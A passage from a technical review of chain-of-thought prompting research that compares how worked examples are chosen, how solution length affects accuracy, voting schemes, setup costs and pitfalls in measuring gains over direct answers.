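Fu and colleagues also tested choosing examples by question length on GSM8K, where they could compare it with choosing by number of steps. Examples with short, medium and long questions scored 49.0%, 51.0% and 52.5%. The order is as predicted, but the highest and lowest scores differ by only seven correct answers, and the examples with the longest questions scored the same as random examples.

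For MathQA, Fu and colleagues measured complexity by the length of the small program attached to each problem. Prompts built from problems with short, medium and long programs scored 37.5%, 33.5% and 43.5%. The paper describes more complex prompts as consistently better on both measures, but on MathQA the medium ones did worst. Question length looks like a weak substitute for counting steps, at least on GSM8K.

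### Easy or hard questions

The version that Fu and colleagues published at ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference, still contradicts itself on whether complex examples help more on easy or on hard GSM8K questions. The data are probably too noisy to settle this. If the 200 questions split into five equal groups by number of steps, each group's score would have a standard error of about 8 points.

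### Longer solutions to the same problems

One can rule out difficulty as the explanation by keeping the same problem and lengthening its solution. Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models* by having GPT-4 add up to five kinds of step to each worked example: explaining the important words, rereading the question, summarizing progress so far, checking the answer and writing an equation. They tested the lengthened examples on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using two starting sets. One was the hand-written set from Wei and colleagues, and the other came from Auto-CoT, a method that automatically picks varied questions and has the model write the solutions.

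| Dataset | Hand-written | Hand-written, lengthened | Auto-CoT | Auto-CoT, lengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 93.5 | 97.0 | 94.0 | 97.2 |
| GSM8K | 64.7 | 70.1 | 65.8 | 78.8 |
| AQuA | 55.0 | 62.5 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| SingleEq | 92.1 | 89.0 | 92.0 | 92.7 |
| SVAMP | 82.3 | 85.2 | 81.9 | 83.7 |
| StrategyQA | 65.3 | 68.9 | 65.3 | 70.3 |
| Last Letter | 75.0 | 77.8 | 73.5 | 71.2 |
| Coin Flip | 92.7 | 97.3 | 93.0 | 99.0 |

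Lengthening the solutions raised scores in 13 of the 16 comparisons, and the average gain across all 16 was a little over 3 points. A gain therefore does not require harder problems. The size of the gain is less certain, because Jin and colleagues report each dataset's score for the number of steps that worked best on it.

The paper describes the added steps as containing no new information, which is true in a narrow sense, but a model that imitates them does useful work. One example asks whether somebody in Tokyo could take a taxi to the Metropolitan Museum of Art, and its solution first considers each place by name. A model that copies this approach will recall where the places are before it answers, unlike a model that only pads its chain with dots.

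Asking for more steps also worked without examples. When the trigger phrase became "Let's think step by step, you must think more steps", accuracy rose from 64.1% to 76.1% on GSM8K and from 58.3% to 72.6% on StrategyQA. Accuracy didn't change on SingleEq, SVAMP or Last Letter.

Shortening the examples had the opposite effect. When GPT-4 was used to merge two neighboring sentences of a solution, with the aim of keeping all the information, accuracy fell to about the level of prompting without examples. The drop is surprisingly large for such a small edit. By comparison, the terse examples that Wei and colleagues tried on LaMDA lowered accuracy by only 3 points.

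Jin and colleagues conclude that the length of a chain matters more than whether it is correct, but they tested this with small errors. In one example, they changed "10 + 38 = 48" to "10 + 8 = 48" and left the next line, which repeats the sum correctly, unchanged. A model could easily treat this as a typo. Such errors had little effect on arithmetic but reduced performance more on tasks like Coin Flip, where each step depends on the one before.

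A stronger test changed the numbers in the questions so that they no longer matched the solutions. In one altered example, Wendy uploads 66 pictures and puts 89 of them in one album, but the solution starts from 54 pictures. With such examples, the lengthened Auto-CoT prompt still scored 75.2% on GSM8K, compared with 78.8% when the questions matched the solutions and 65.8% for the shorter prompt with matching questions. The model evidently learned the form of a solution from the examples but very little from their content. This helps explain why two wrong solutions among Fu and colleagues' eight examples did no obvious harm.

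### Why there might be a best length

Jin and colleagues found that accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each added step, up to six. In *When More is Less*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that accuracy rises and then falls as a chain gets longer, with a peak that depends on the model and the task.

Their cleanest evidence comes from small GPT-2 models that they trained only on addition. A control token told the model how many additions to do in each step, so the researchers could set the length of the chain for any problem. For sums with 24 additions, they report these results:

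| Additions per step | Steps | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 68 |
| 2 | 12 | 89 |
| 3 | 8 | 94 |
| 4 | 6 | 95 |
| 5 | 5 | 96 |

Doing one addition at a time was the worst of these options. Using very few steps also hurt, because each step then has to do too much.

Wu and colleagues explain the peak with a simple model. Let $T$ be the number of additions, $N$ the number of steps, and $M$ the model's capability. At each step, the model can choose the wrong thing to calculate, with probability $\sigma$, or it can calculate it wrongly, with probability $T/(NM)$. If every step has to be right, accuracy is proportional to

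$$A(N) = \left[(1-\sigma)\left(1 - \frac{T}{NM}\right)\right]^N.$$

Adding steps makes each calculation easier but gives the model more chances to go wrong. With $T = 24$, $M = 48$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, the formula gives an accuracy of 49.5% for one step, 56.3% for four and 47.4% for 24. For a model twice as capable ($M = 96$), accuracy peaks at two steps instead of four. The formula assumes that mistakes are never corrected, which is reasonable for a tiny model doing sums but not for a reasoning model that checks its work.

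Wu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Qwen2.5 models, which follow instructions but aren't reasoning models. They chose 30 of the hardest MATH questions for each model and sampled 60 solutions per question. Following Fu and colleagues, they varied the length by using three sets of eight worked examples, from simple to complex. The best length fell from 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 4 for the 72-billion-parameter model. These numbers are coarse because the researchers grouped solutions into bins five lines wide. Their formula also divides the line count by five, so 14 and 4 may even be numbers of bins instead of lines.

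In another test, on 100 questions, the best solution length tended to be longer for harder questions, with a correlation of 0.57 for the smallest model and between 0.30 and 0.47 for four others. For the 72B model, solutions of the best length scored as much as 40 points higher than the longest ones. Part of that gap is an artifact, because the researchers used the same scores to identify the best length. They also did not fully control solution length. A model may write a long solution because it is stuck, in which case the length did not cause the failure.

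Other work supports the general pattern. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) tracked models during training that rewards right answers. Their reasoning length converged to a value that increased with difficulty, from GSM8K through the five levels of MATH, and was shorter for more capable models. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) uses a different theory to derive a best length that also shrinks as capability increases. It also reports that there is no single best length for problems from AIME, an American high-school competition, because they vary in difficulty.

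### Voting among the longest chains

Fu and colleagues applied their rule to the model's outputs as well as to the examples. Their version of self-consistency, called complexity-based consistency, samples $N = 50$ chains, keeps the $K$ chains with the most steps, and returns the most common answer among them. When $K = N$, this is ordinary self-consistency.

In the paper's own illustration, $N$ is 5 and $K$ is 3:

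| Chain | Steps | Answer | Among the three longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 100 | yes |
| B | 3 | 100 | no |
| C | 2 | 100 | no |
| D | 5 | 200 | yes |
| E | 6 | 200 | yes |

A majority vote over all five chains gives 100, by three to two. A vote over only A, D and E gives 200, by two to one. The shorter chains are left out because they may rely on shortcuts.

The same rule can pick a wrong answer. In the restaurant problem from Kojima and colleagues' tests, the right answer was 35. Suppose three chains stop there, while two add the eight children and reach 43. The full vote gives 35, but the unnecessary step makes the wrong chains longer, so a vote among the three longest gives 43. The method therefore helps only if skipped steps are more common than unnecessary ones.

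On the validation questions, a $K$ of around 30 to 40 worked best, and restricting the vote raised GSM8K accuracy from 67.0% to 71.0%. The gains on the test questions were much smaller.

| Model | Dataset | All 50 chains vote | Only the longest vote | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | 71.5 | 72.6 | +1.1 |
| text-davinci-002 | MultiArith | 97.3 | 98.7 | +1.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | MathQA | 49.5 | 50.2 | +0.7 |
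| code-davinci-002 | GSM8K | 82.6 | 82.9 | +0.3 |
| code-davinci-002 | MultiArith | 99.7 | 99.8 | +0.1 |
| code-davinci-002 | MathQA | 58.6 | 60.0 | +1.4 |

All six results are gains, but they add up to only about 40 extra correct answers out of roughly 5,000. The largest, on GSM8K with text-davinci-002, is about 15 questions. The difference from the validation result is what one would expect if the researchers tried several values of $K$ on 200 questions and kept the best. The restricted vote requires no extra sampling beyond the 50 chains used for ordinary voting, but it improves accuracy only slightly.

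### Reasoning models and shorter chains

For reasoning models, choosing the answer with the shortest chain works better than choosing the one with the longest. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 answers per question from four open reasoning models, the largest a 670-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1. They compared the answer with the shortest chain, the answer with the longest, and a random one. These are the averages for three mathematics competitions with 30 problems each.

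| Model | Shortest chain | Random chain | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 |
| R1-32B | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 |
| R1-670B | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 |

The longest chain did worst for every model. It scored 5 to 13 points lower than a random chain on GPQA Diamond. A token limit didn't cause these losses, because the researchers left out unfinished chains.

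The evidence for choosing the shortest chain is weaker than the evidence against choosing the longest. For three of the four models, the shortest chain scored only 2 to 5 points higher than a random one, a small difference on 90 problems. On individual tests it sometimes scored lower, for instance by 5.6 points with QwQ-32B on AIME 2025.

Hassid and colleagues turned this into a voting method called short-m@k. It starts $k$ chains at once, stops the rest when the first $m$ finish, and takes a vote among those $m$. A tie goes to the answer from the shortest of the tied chains. With $m = 3$, the method beat ordinary voting on the competition problems for the same number of thinking tokens. For R1-670B, the gain was about 4 points at an average of 100,000 tokens per problem. The method also took up to 33% less time, because it doesn't wait for the slowest chain.

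The preference for short chains applies only among answers to the same question, since harder problems still need more reasoning. R1-670B's correct answers averaged 13,000 tokens on the easiest third of the competition problems and 23,000 on the hardest third, where its wrong answers averaged 31,700. On the hardest third of GPQA Diamond, however, right answers weren't shorter than wrong ones for any of the four models, so length is evidently a poor guide to correctness when a question is hard enough.

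*Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (2026) also finds that longer chains are more often wrong. It criticizes short-m@k for discarding the longest chains, some of which are right, and proposes a vote that takes length into account instead. An earlier method from Wu and colleagues doesn't assume in advance whether long or short chains are better. It groups chains by length and counts votes only from the three groups whose members agree with each other most. This beat an ordinary vote on 100 GPQA questions with two small non-reasoning models.

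Length also explains the results of a more elaborate way of choosing chains, which scores each one by the model's confidence in its tokens. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, compared the two methods on 16 chains for each of 500 mathematics problems and found that ranking the chains by length alone did at least as well. After accounting for length, the confidence score gave no information about which chains were right.

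### Do the findings conflict?

Fu and colleagues (2022) and Hassid and colleagues (2025) each tested favoring longer chains and favoring shorter ones. In their tests, Fu and colleagues found that voting among the chains with the fewest steps was always worse than voting among all of them, while Hassid and colleagues found that the longest chain was always worse than a random one. So the better choice changed from longer chains to shorter ones between the two sets of models and problems.

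The most likely reason is that "short" means very different things in the two cases. The shortest chains from the reasoning models averaged between about 5,800 and 12,800 tokens on the competition problems. Even the lower figure is probably more than twice the length of Fu and colleagues' entire prompt of eight complex examples. A model that writes three lines may well have skipped something it needed, which is less of a concern after 10,000 tokens. If accuracy rises and then falls as chains get longer, the 2022 models were mostly in the range where it rises and the reasoning models in the range where it falls.

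*How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) finds that a model solves a given question only if its chain is longer than some minimum number of tokens. *Critical Thinking* (2025) finds that the best length differs for each combination of model and task, and is higher for reasoning models than for models trained only to follow instructions. Reasoning models therefore don't need less text than other models, though they often write more than they need.

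Reasoning training can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen2.5 models that Wu and colleagues tested also did worse with their longest solutions. Their results suggest that for ordinary models, too, the best number of steps falls as the models improve. So Fu and colleagues' rule of preferring more steps may have suited the models of 2022 better than it suits any capable model today.

Long chains are often long because the model keeps abandoning one approach for another, so the poor results of the longest ones shouldn't be read as the effect of writing more. Hassid and colleagues counted words such as "wait" and "however", which often mark a change of direction. R1-32B averaged 352 of these words in its wrong chains and 95 in its right ones. Even among chains of similar length, the right ones usually had fewer.

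To test the effect of length directly, Hassid and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 questions, using either the shortest, the longest or a random one of ten sampled chains for each question. The average competition score was 57.9% after training on the shortest chains, 56.3% after random ones and 56.0% after the longest. Shorter chains did better, as in their other results, but the effect was much smaller than the 12 to 20 points that separated the longest chains from random ones in those results. The trained models also differed little in output length. The one trained on the shortest chains used only 6% fewer tokens than the one trained on random chains.

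## The work each method takes to set up

A trigger phrase requires no written solutions, but a program has to call the model twice and find the answer in its output. Someone using worked examples has to supply solutions that suit the task, but then one call is enough.

### Preparation and running costs

Kojima and colleagues covered their 12 datasets with one trigger phrase, six answer triggers and four parsers (for numbers, option letters, yes or no, and free text). A new dataset with numerical answers would need no additions unless someone wanted to search for a better trigger phrase.

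Worked examples take more preparation because different tasks need different solutions. Wei and colleagues wrote 37 examples by hand for ten of the same datasets. Five arithmetic datasets share a set of eight, and each of the others has its own set of four to eight. Every example also has to end with "The answer is" followed by the answer. When the model leaves those words out, the program Kojima and colleagues used searches backward from the end of the output for anything in the right format.

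Researchers disagree about how much work it takes to write worked examples. *Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls writing eight examples trivial, while *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls the effort nontrivial. Eight short solutions don't take long to write, but finding out which eight work well takes longer because each candidate set needs a test on questions with known answers.

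In late 2022, Fu and colleagues put the cost of testing one prompt on 200 questions with GPT-3 at $6 to $8, or $12 to $24 with 50 sampled solutions per question. With one solution per question, all 1,319 GSM8K test questions would have cost about $40 to $53. Sampling 50 solutions cost only two or three times as much as sampling one, probably because OpenAI charged for the long prompt once per question rather than once per solution.

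The prompt was most of the text the model had to process. The eight complex examples for GSM8K have about 8,400 characters, or roughly 2,100 tokens at four characters per token, and the model processes them again for every question. With the trigger phrase, the two calls together take in fewer than 300 tokens for a GSM8K question of average length, even if the reasoning uses all 128 tokens that Kojima and colleagues allowed. The phrase therefore takes less computation to run as well as less effort to write.

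Caching reduces the computation needed for long prompts. If the same examples precede every question, a program can store and reuse the model's internal results for those examples. In *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, Purohit and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason to prefer a fixed set of examples over one that changes with each question.

### Examples from the wrong task

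Kojima and colleagues tested what happens when the examples don't suit the task. They put worked examples for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, in front of arithmetic problems.

| Dataset | Direct answers | CommonsenseQA examples | Trigger phrase | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 17.7 | 27.0 | 78.7 | 88.2 |
| AQUA-RAT | 22.4 | 31.9 | 33.5 | 39.0 |

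On MultiArith, the wrong examples scored 61 points lower than the right ones and 52 points lower than the phrase. Elsewhere the paper reports 93.0 for eight matched examples on this dataset, with no explanation for the difference, but the gap is large either way. The model could solve most of these problems, so the wrong examples must have kept it from doing so.

The mismatched examples did much less damage on AQUA-RAT, which is multiple-choice like CommonsenseQA. Accuracy was 7.1 points lower than with matched examples and 1.6 points lower than with the trigger phrase. The second gap is four questions out of 254. Kojima and colleagues take this as a sign that a model uses examples mostly to infer the answer format and much less to learn the task.

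That explanation may be right, but two datasets are thin evidence for it. Mismatched examples improved on direct answers by almost the same amount, 9.3 points on MultiArith and 9.5 on AQUA-RAT. The loss from using them looks small on AQUA-RAT partly because matched examples gained only 16.6 points there, compared with 70.5 on MultiArith. Either way, someone who has no examples for a task is better off using the trigger phrase than borrowing examples from a different task.

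The parts of each example have to fit together too. Zhang and colleagues shuffled one part at a time among the hand-written examples and tested the result on MultiArith. Accuracy was 91.7% with the intact examples. It fell to 73.8% when they shuffled the questions, 43.8% when they shuffled the reasoning, and 17.0% when they shuffled the answers, which is no better than having the model answer directly. Examples whose answers don't follow from their reasoning evidently lead the model to give answers that don't follow from its own reasoning.

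### Eight solutions or ten thousand

Fu and colleagues compared their rule with three other ways of choosing examples, on 200 validation questions per dataset. Two of these use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts get similar lists. Centroid selection takes the questions whose embeddings are closest to all the others, on the theory that they are the most typical. Retrieval finds the training questions most similar to each test question, so every test question gets its own prompt.

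| Selection | Solutions needed | GSM8K | MultiArith | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8 | 52.5 | 86.5 | 33.0 |
| Centroid | 8 | 52.0 | 92.0 | 32.0 |
| Retrieval | 10,000 or more | 56.0 | 88.0 | 69.5 |
| Most complex | 8 | 58.5 | 93.0 | 42.5 |

Complex examples did best on GSM8K and MultiArith, but they beat the runner-up by five questions on GSM8K and two on MultiArith. Typical questions did no better than random ones on two of the three datasets.

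Retrieval won on MathQA by 27 points, or 54 questions. Fu and colleagues explain that many of the validation questions nearly duplicate training questions. One might ask about 8 apples plus 9 bananas and the other about 10 apples plus 5 bananas. The model then only has to repeat a calculation with new numbers, which makes its score a poor measure of reasoning. The higher score still matters to anyone who wants right answers, so a company whose customers keep asking variations of the same question should probably use retrieval.

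Retrieval often requires writing fewer than 10,000 solutions. GSM8K has only 7,473 training questions, and both it and MathQA already include written solutions. For a dataset without them, one could write solutions only for the questions that the search returns. With eight examples per prompt, 200 test questions need at most 1,600 solutions, which is still 200 times as many as a fixed set of eight needs.

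### How much the complex examples contributed

Fu and colleagues made several changes to their GSM8K prompt and recorded the validation accuracy after each one.

| With greedy decoding | Accuracy | With a vote over 50 solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written examples | 43.5 | Hand-written examples | 55.5 |
| Add the trigger phrase | 48.5 | Add the phrase, change "Q:" to "Question:" | 61.0 |
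| Switch to complex examples | 54.0 | Switch to complex examples | 67.0 |
| Change "Q:" to "Question:" | 58.0 | Count only the longest solutions | 71.0 |

According to the paper's caption, more than half of the improvement comes from choosing complex examples and complex outputs. This is true only for the right half of the table. With greedy decoding, complexity accounts for

$$\frac{54.0 - 48.5}{58.0 - 43.5} = \frac{5.5}{14.5} \approx 38\%$$

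of the improvement. With voting, it accounts for

$$\frac{(67.0 - 61.0) + (71.0 - 67.0)}{71.0 - 55.5} = \frac{10.0}{15.5} \approx 65\%.$$

Four of those ten points come from counting only the longest solutions, a change that added at most 1.4 points on the test questions. Without that change, the share under voting is 6.0 of 11.5 points, or 52%.

The other 9 points under greedy decoding came from adding five words and spelling out "Question", neither of which requires annotation. Each step accounts for only 8 to 11 questions, and Fu and colleagues measured every change on top of the earlier ones, so a different order could divide the gain differently. Still, it makes sense to try these edits before spending an afternoon writing better examples.

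### Letting the model write the solutions

The two methods can also work together. Zhang and colleagues use the trigger phrase to produce worked examples, which removes the need for a human author. Their method, Auto-CoT, needs a collection of questions but no answers:

1. Compute an embedding for every question and group the questions into eight clusters of similar ones.
2. In each cluster, start with the question nearest the center and have the model solve it with "Let's think step by step".
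3. Keep the result if the question has at most 60 tokens and the solution at most five steps. Otherwise, try the next question in the cluster.
4. Put the eight results together as the prompt.

For most arithmetic datasets, the answer also has to appear in the reasoning, which catches some of the cases where the two don't match.

The clusters are used because retrieving the most similar questions did worse than choosing questions at random, scoring 82.8% on MultiArith compared with 86.2%. The model had written the solutions in these prompts itself, and it tended to make the same mistake on similar questions. In one test question, a chef has cooked 8 of 15 potatoes, each potato takes 9 minutes, and the model has to work out how long the rest will take. The retrieved examples were also about potatoes, and their solutions gave the total for all the potatoes instead of the rest. The model copied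 this mistake and answered 135 minutes. With random examples, it correctly answered 63.

Zhang and colleagues retested the model on the 128 MultiArith questions it had got wrong with the trigger phrase alone. It still failed on 60 of them when given similar examples, but on only 33 when given random ones. The errors were also concentrated in one of eight question clusters, where the phrase led to wrong answers on 52.3% of the questions, compared with 21.3% overall. Taking one question from each cluster means that at most one example comes from the worst cluster.

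With text-davinci-002, Auto-CoT matched or beat the hand-written examples on all ten datasets. Its lead was one point or less on eight of them and averaged about one point across all ten. With code-davinci-002, Auto-CoT was ahead on GSM8K (62.8% against 59.4%) and AddSub (91.9% against 84.6%) but behind on MultiArith (93.2% against 96.8%). These results suggest that the model's own solutions, which required no annotation, were about as good as the eight that people had written.

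Auto-CoT limits its examples to five steps because model-written solutions are more often wrong when they are long. Fu and colleagues instead favor longer examples, which average nine steps on GSM8K. Auto-CoT's limits and answer check cut the average number of wrong examples from 3 in eight to 1.7 on GSM8K, and from 5 to 1.7 on AddSub.

Some examples still contained errors. In one printed GSM8K example, Laurel gets 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at her baby shower and 15 from her mother. The total is 24 + 48 + 15 = 87, but the solution omits the first 24 and gives 63. In another, a shop has 100 customers on the first day, 150 on the second and 500 over three days, and the solution counts all 500 as third-day customers. Zhang and colleagues found that such errors do little harm if the examples are varied. On MultiArith, accuracy didn't fall much even when half of the examples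 were wrong.

Auto-CoT needs a batch of questions before it can form clusters. For questions that arrive over time, Zhang and colleagues tried a version that answers the first batch of 30 with the trigger phrase alone and builds examples from the results. From the second batch on, it did about as well as hand-written examples.

### Annotating the questions a model is unsure about

Active-Prompt, a method by Diao and colleagues, uses a model's answers to choose which questions a person should solve by hand. It draws 1,000 training questions at random and has the model answer each one ten times. The person then writes solutions for the questions on which the answers vary most, usually eight of them.

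The simplest measure of variation is disagreement, $u = h/k$, where $h$ is the number of different answers among $k$ samples. Entropy also takes into account how often each answer occurs:

$$u = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of samples with answer $j$. Take the restaurant problem, whose right answer is $35, and suppose that nine samples say 35 and one says 43. Disagreement is 2/10 and entropy is 0.33. If the samples split five to five, disagreement is still 2/10 but entropy rises to 0.69. The difference matters most for yes-or-no questions, where there can never be more than two answers.

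Asking the model how confident it was didn't work. In one problem, a car's tires turn 145,000 times a month and last for 10,440,000 turns, which is 72 months or 6 years. The model divided the wrong way round, answered 0.0139 years, and rated its confidence in that answer as very high.

The fairest comparison is with randomly chosen questions that the same person annotated in the same way. These scores use a vote over 40 samples, and the average covers eight datasets.

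| Model | Test | Random | Disagreement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | 63.9 | 73.2 | 71.1 |
| text-davinci-002 | Average | 71.8 | 74.9 | 75.3 |
| code-davinci-002 | GSM8K | 78.6 | 82.2 | 83.4 |
| code-davinci-002 | Average | 79.4 | 80.9 | 81.6 |

Choosing uncertain questions improved results by only 1.5 to 3.5 points on average. Questions selected with one model also worked for others. The 73.2% for text-davinci-002 came from questions selected with code-davinci-002, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did slightly better on GSM8K with questions selected using Llama 2 70B, an open model, than with questions selected using GPT-3.5 Turbo itself (78.7% against 77.1%). The 10,000 calls needed for selection can therefore be run on a cheap model.

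Writing new solutions by hand was the least necessary part of the setup. When Diao and colleagues replaced the solutions they had written with those included in GSM8K, code-davinci-002's score rose from 82.2% to 84.0%.

They also compared Active-Prompt with complexity-based prompting on GPT-3.5 Turbo. ASDiv is another set of word problems.

| Examples | GSM8K | ASDiv | SVAMP | SingleEq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
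| Hand-written | 74.2 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 95.0 |
| Hand-written, lengthened | 69.4 | 69.2 | 70.4 | 83.2 |
| Most steps | 76.3 | 82.4 | 79.9 | 93.3 |
| Most uncertain | 77.1 | 83.6 | 85.5 | 96.0 |

The two selection rules differed by only about 11 questions on GSM8K. This isn't too surprising, because questions that confuse a model tend to need several steps. On the easier datasets, complex examples did worse than the old hand-written ones, including by 3.9 points on SVAMP. That counts against Fu and colleagues' idea that hard examples also cover the easy cases, at least for this model.

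The second row conflicts with the results from Jin and colleagues, who gained 5 points on GSM8K by lengthening the same hand-written examples for the same family of models. Diao and colleagues lengthened the solutions to about 155 words each and lost 5 points. The two teams must have added different kinds of text, so length alone does not reliably predict accuracy.

### Testing whole sets of examples

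All of these rules judge examples one at a time. Purohit and colleagues instead look for good sets of five. They treat the search as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a gambler tries to find the machines that pay best without wasting many coins on the rest. Here each possible set of examples is a machine, and each coin is one test of a set on 20 validation questions.

There are far too many sets to test them all, so the method, CASE, predicts the accuracy of a set $S$ with a simple formula:

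$$\hat{\rho}(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i s_i.$$

Here $s_i$ is the average similarity between example $i$ and the validation questions, and $\alpha_i$ is a weight that the program re-estimates after every test, so testing one set also improves the predictions for other sets that share examples with it. CASE keeps a list of the ten sets that look best and five challengers, tests whichever set would best settle the order between them, and stops when the order is clear enough. The formula adds up each example's contribution separately, so it can't represent two examples that help only in combination, even though Purohit and colleagues criticize other methods for ignoring such interactions.

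On GSM8K, CASE's search took 480 calls, enough to test about 24 sets of examples if each call answers one question. EXPLORA, an earlier method that also tests whole sets, took 3,619 calls. These are some of the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with five examples per prompt and no voting. Mistral 7B, a small open model, chose the examples for CASE.

| Selection | GSM8K | AQUA-RAT | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
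| Random | 67.8 | 49.8 | 81.0 |
| Chosen by hand | 73.5 | 44.9 | 73.1 |
| Retrieval | 53.1 | 52.8 | 81.8 |
| Active-Prompt | 71.2 | 51.6 | 74.5 |
| EXPLORA | 77.9 | 53.5 | 85.7 |
| CASE | 79.9 | 54.7 | 84.5 |

Testing sets directly seems to work better than any rule of thumb in this comparison. Two of the rules, shown in the middle rows, did worse here than in earlier papers. Retrieval scored 15 points below random choice on GSM8K, whereas Fu and colleagues had found it slightly better than random. Active-Prompt scored below examples chosen by hand on GSM8K, whereas Diao and colleagues had found it better. Selection rules can easily lose their advantage from one paper to the next, so it makes sense to test the chosen examples before relying on them.

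With the newer GPT-4o mini, CASE reached 91.1% on GSM8K, compared with 76.2% for LENS, another selection method. Purohit and colleagues don't report a score for that model with random examples or with no examples, so it is unclear how much careful selection improves the model's accuracy.

### Mixing easy and hard examples

In *Tailored Teaching with Balanced Difficulty*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that a prompt should contain both easy and hard examples. They work with multimodal models, which answer questions about images. As in Active-Prompt, the model answers each training question ten times, and a question counts as hard if more than half of the answers are different. A separate model, trained on ChatGPT's rankings, scores how complex each question is. The prompt then includes equal numbers of examples from four groups: hard and complex, hard and simple, easy and complex,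 and easy and simple. The solutions come from the datasets.

These are average scores over five benchmarks.

| Model | Trigger phrase | Random | Auto-CoT | Active-Prompt | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 41.8 | 58.4 | 54.3 | 52.8 | 60.8 |
| LLaVA 7B | 22.5 | 40.7 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 18.7 | 42.0 | 39.7 | 40.7 | 43.2 |

The mixed examples had the best average for all three models, but they beat random ones by only 1.2 to 2.4 points. The paper emphasizes their much larger lead over the trigger phrase, but part of that lead probably comes from answer format rather than reasoning. On TextVQA, which asks about text in images, LLaVA scored 0.3% with the phrase and about 20% with any kind of examples. With a score as low as 0.3%, LLaVA was probably giving its answers in the wrong form, and any example would show it the right one.

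However, the accuracy of random selection varied by more than 5 points over five draws. Prompts with only hard examples did fairly well but worse than mixed ones. This is evidence against always preferring difficult examples, though the models were small and the kind of task differed from Fu and colleagues' word problems. The selection also takes a lot of computation. For each of the two largest benchmarks, the researchers drew 10,000 training questions, which means 100,000 calls per model to choose one prompt.

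### The costs side by side

The table below compares the methods for a dataset like GSM8K, without voting. If the training questions already have solutions, nobody needs to write the solutions in the second column. Running the GSM8K test set with 40 votes per question takes over 50,000 calls, five times as many as Active-Prompt needs to choose its examples.

| Method | Human solutions needed | Calls to prepare the prompt | Calls per question | Added to the prompt |
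|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger phrase | 0 | 0 | 2 | 25 characters, then 42 more in the second call |
| Hand-written examples | 8 | 0 | 1 | 8 examples, 3.4 steps each |
| Most complex examples | 8 | 0 | 1 | 8 examples, 9 steps each, 8,400 characters in all |
| Retrieval | Up to the whole training set | 0 | 1 | 8 examples, different for each question |
| Auto-CoT | 0 | 16 or more | 1 | 8 examples, at most 5 steps each |
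| Active-Prompt | 8 | 10,000 | 1 | 8 examples, about 160 words of reasoning each |
| CASE | Every example it tests | 480 | 1 | 5 examples |
| Mixed difficulty | Only the chosen examples | 10 per training question | 1 | Equal numbers from four groups |

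## Measuring the gain correctly

An error in measuring the direct answers distorts the measured gain from chain of thought as much as an error in measuring the chains of thought. The direct answers cause most of the measurement problems, even though they look easier to measure.

### How the prompt asks for the answer

Kojima and colleagues' usual answer prompt, which specified the answer format, inflated the gains they reported on StrategyQA and Coin Flip. These are the scores with that prompt and with a plain "The answer is".

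| Dataset | Answer prompt | Direct answers | Trigger phrase | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | Names the format | 12.7 | 54.8 | +42.1 |
| StrategyQA | Plain | 54.3 | 52.3 | −2.0 |
| Coin Flip | Names the format | 12.8 | 91.4 | +78.6 |
| Coin Flip | Plain | 53.8 | 87.8 | +34.0 |

The wording changed the accuracy of the direct answers by more than 40 points and that of the chain-of-thought answers by less than 4. The direct answers probably scored so far below chance because most outputs contained neither "yes" nor "no", and the parser counted them as wrong. If the answers the parser could read were correct as often as with the plain prompt, it could read only about 23% of the outputs (12.7 / 54.3).

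The plain prompt can inflate the gain. On Date Understanding, direct answers scored 49.3% when the prompt named the options and 33.6% when it didn't, and the gain rose from 18.2 points to 28.2. A fairer comparison uses the best answer prompt for each method. The gain is then 0.5 points on StrategyQA and 37.6 on Coin Flip. Strictly, the prompts should be chosen on a separate set of questions, because choosing them on the test questions favors scores that were high by chance.

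### Requested and forced answers

Another problem is that newer models may reason in writing even when the prompt asks for the answer alone. Ariel and colleagues therefore measured direct answers in two ways. In the requested baseline, the prompt asks for only the final answer. In the forced baseline, a program writes the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stops the model after at most 16 more tokens, which leaves no room for reasoning.

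They illustrate the difference with a MATH-500 question about Remmy, who wants to divide 10 by 2/3 and needs to know what to multiply 10 by. The right answer is 3/2. One of the Qwen3 models replied as follows:

| Condition | Reply | Tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | Explains that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, then gives 3/2 | 84 | right |
| Forced | 10 × 3/2 | 12 | wrong |
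| Chain of thought | Works through the problem, then gives 3/2 | 218 | right |

On this question, chain of thought gains nothing over the requested answer, because the requested answer already contains a chain of thought.

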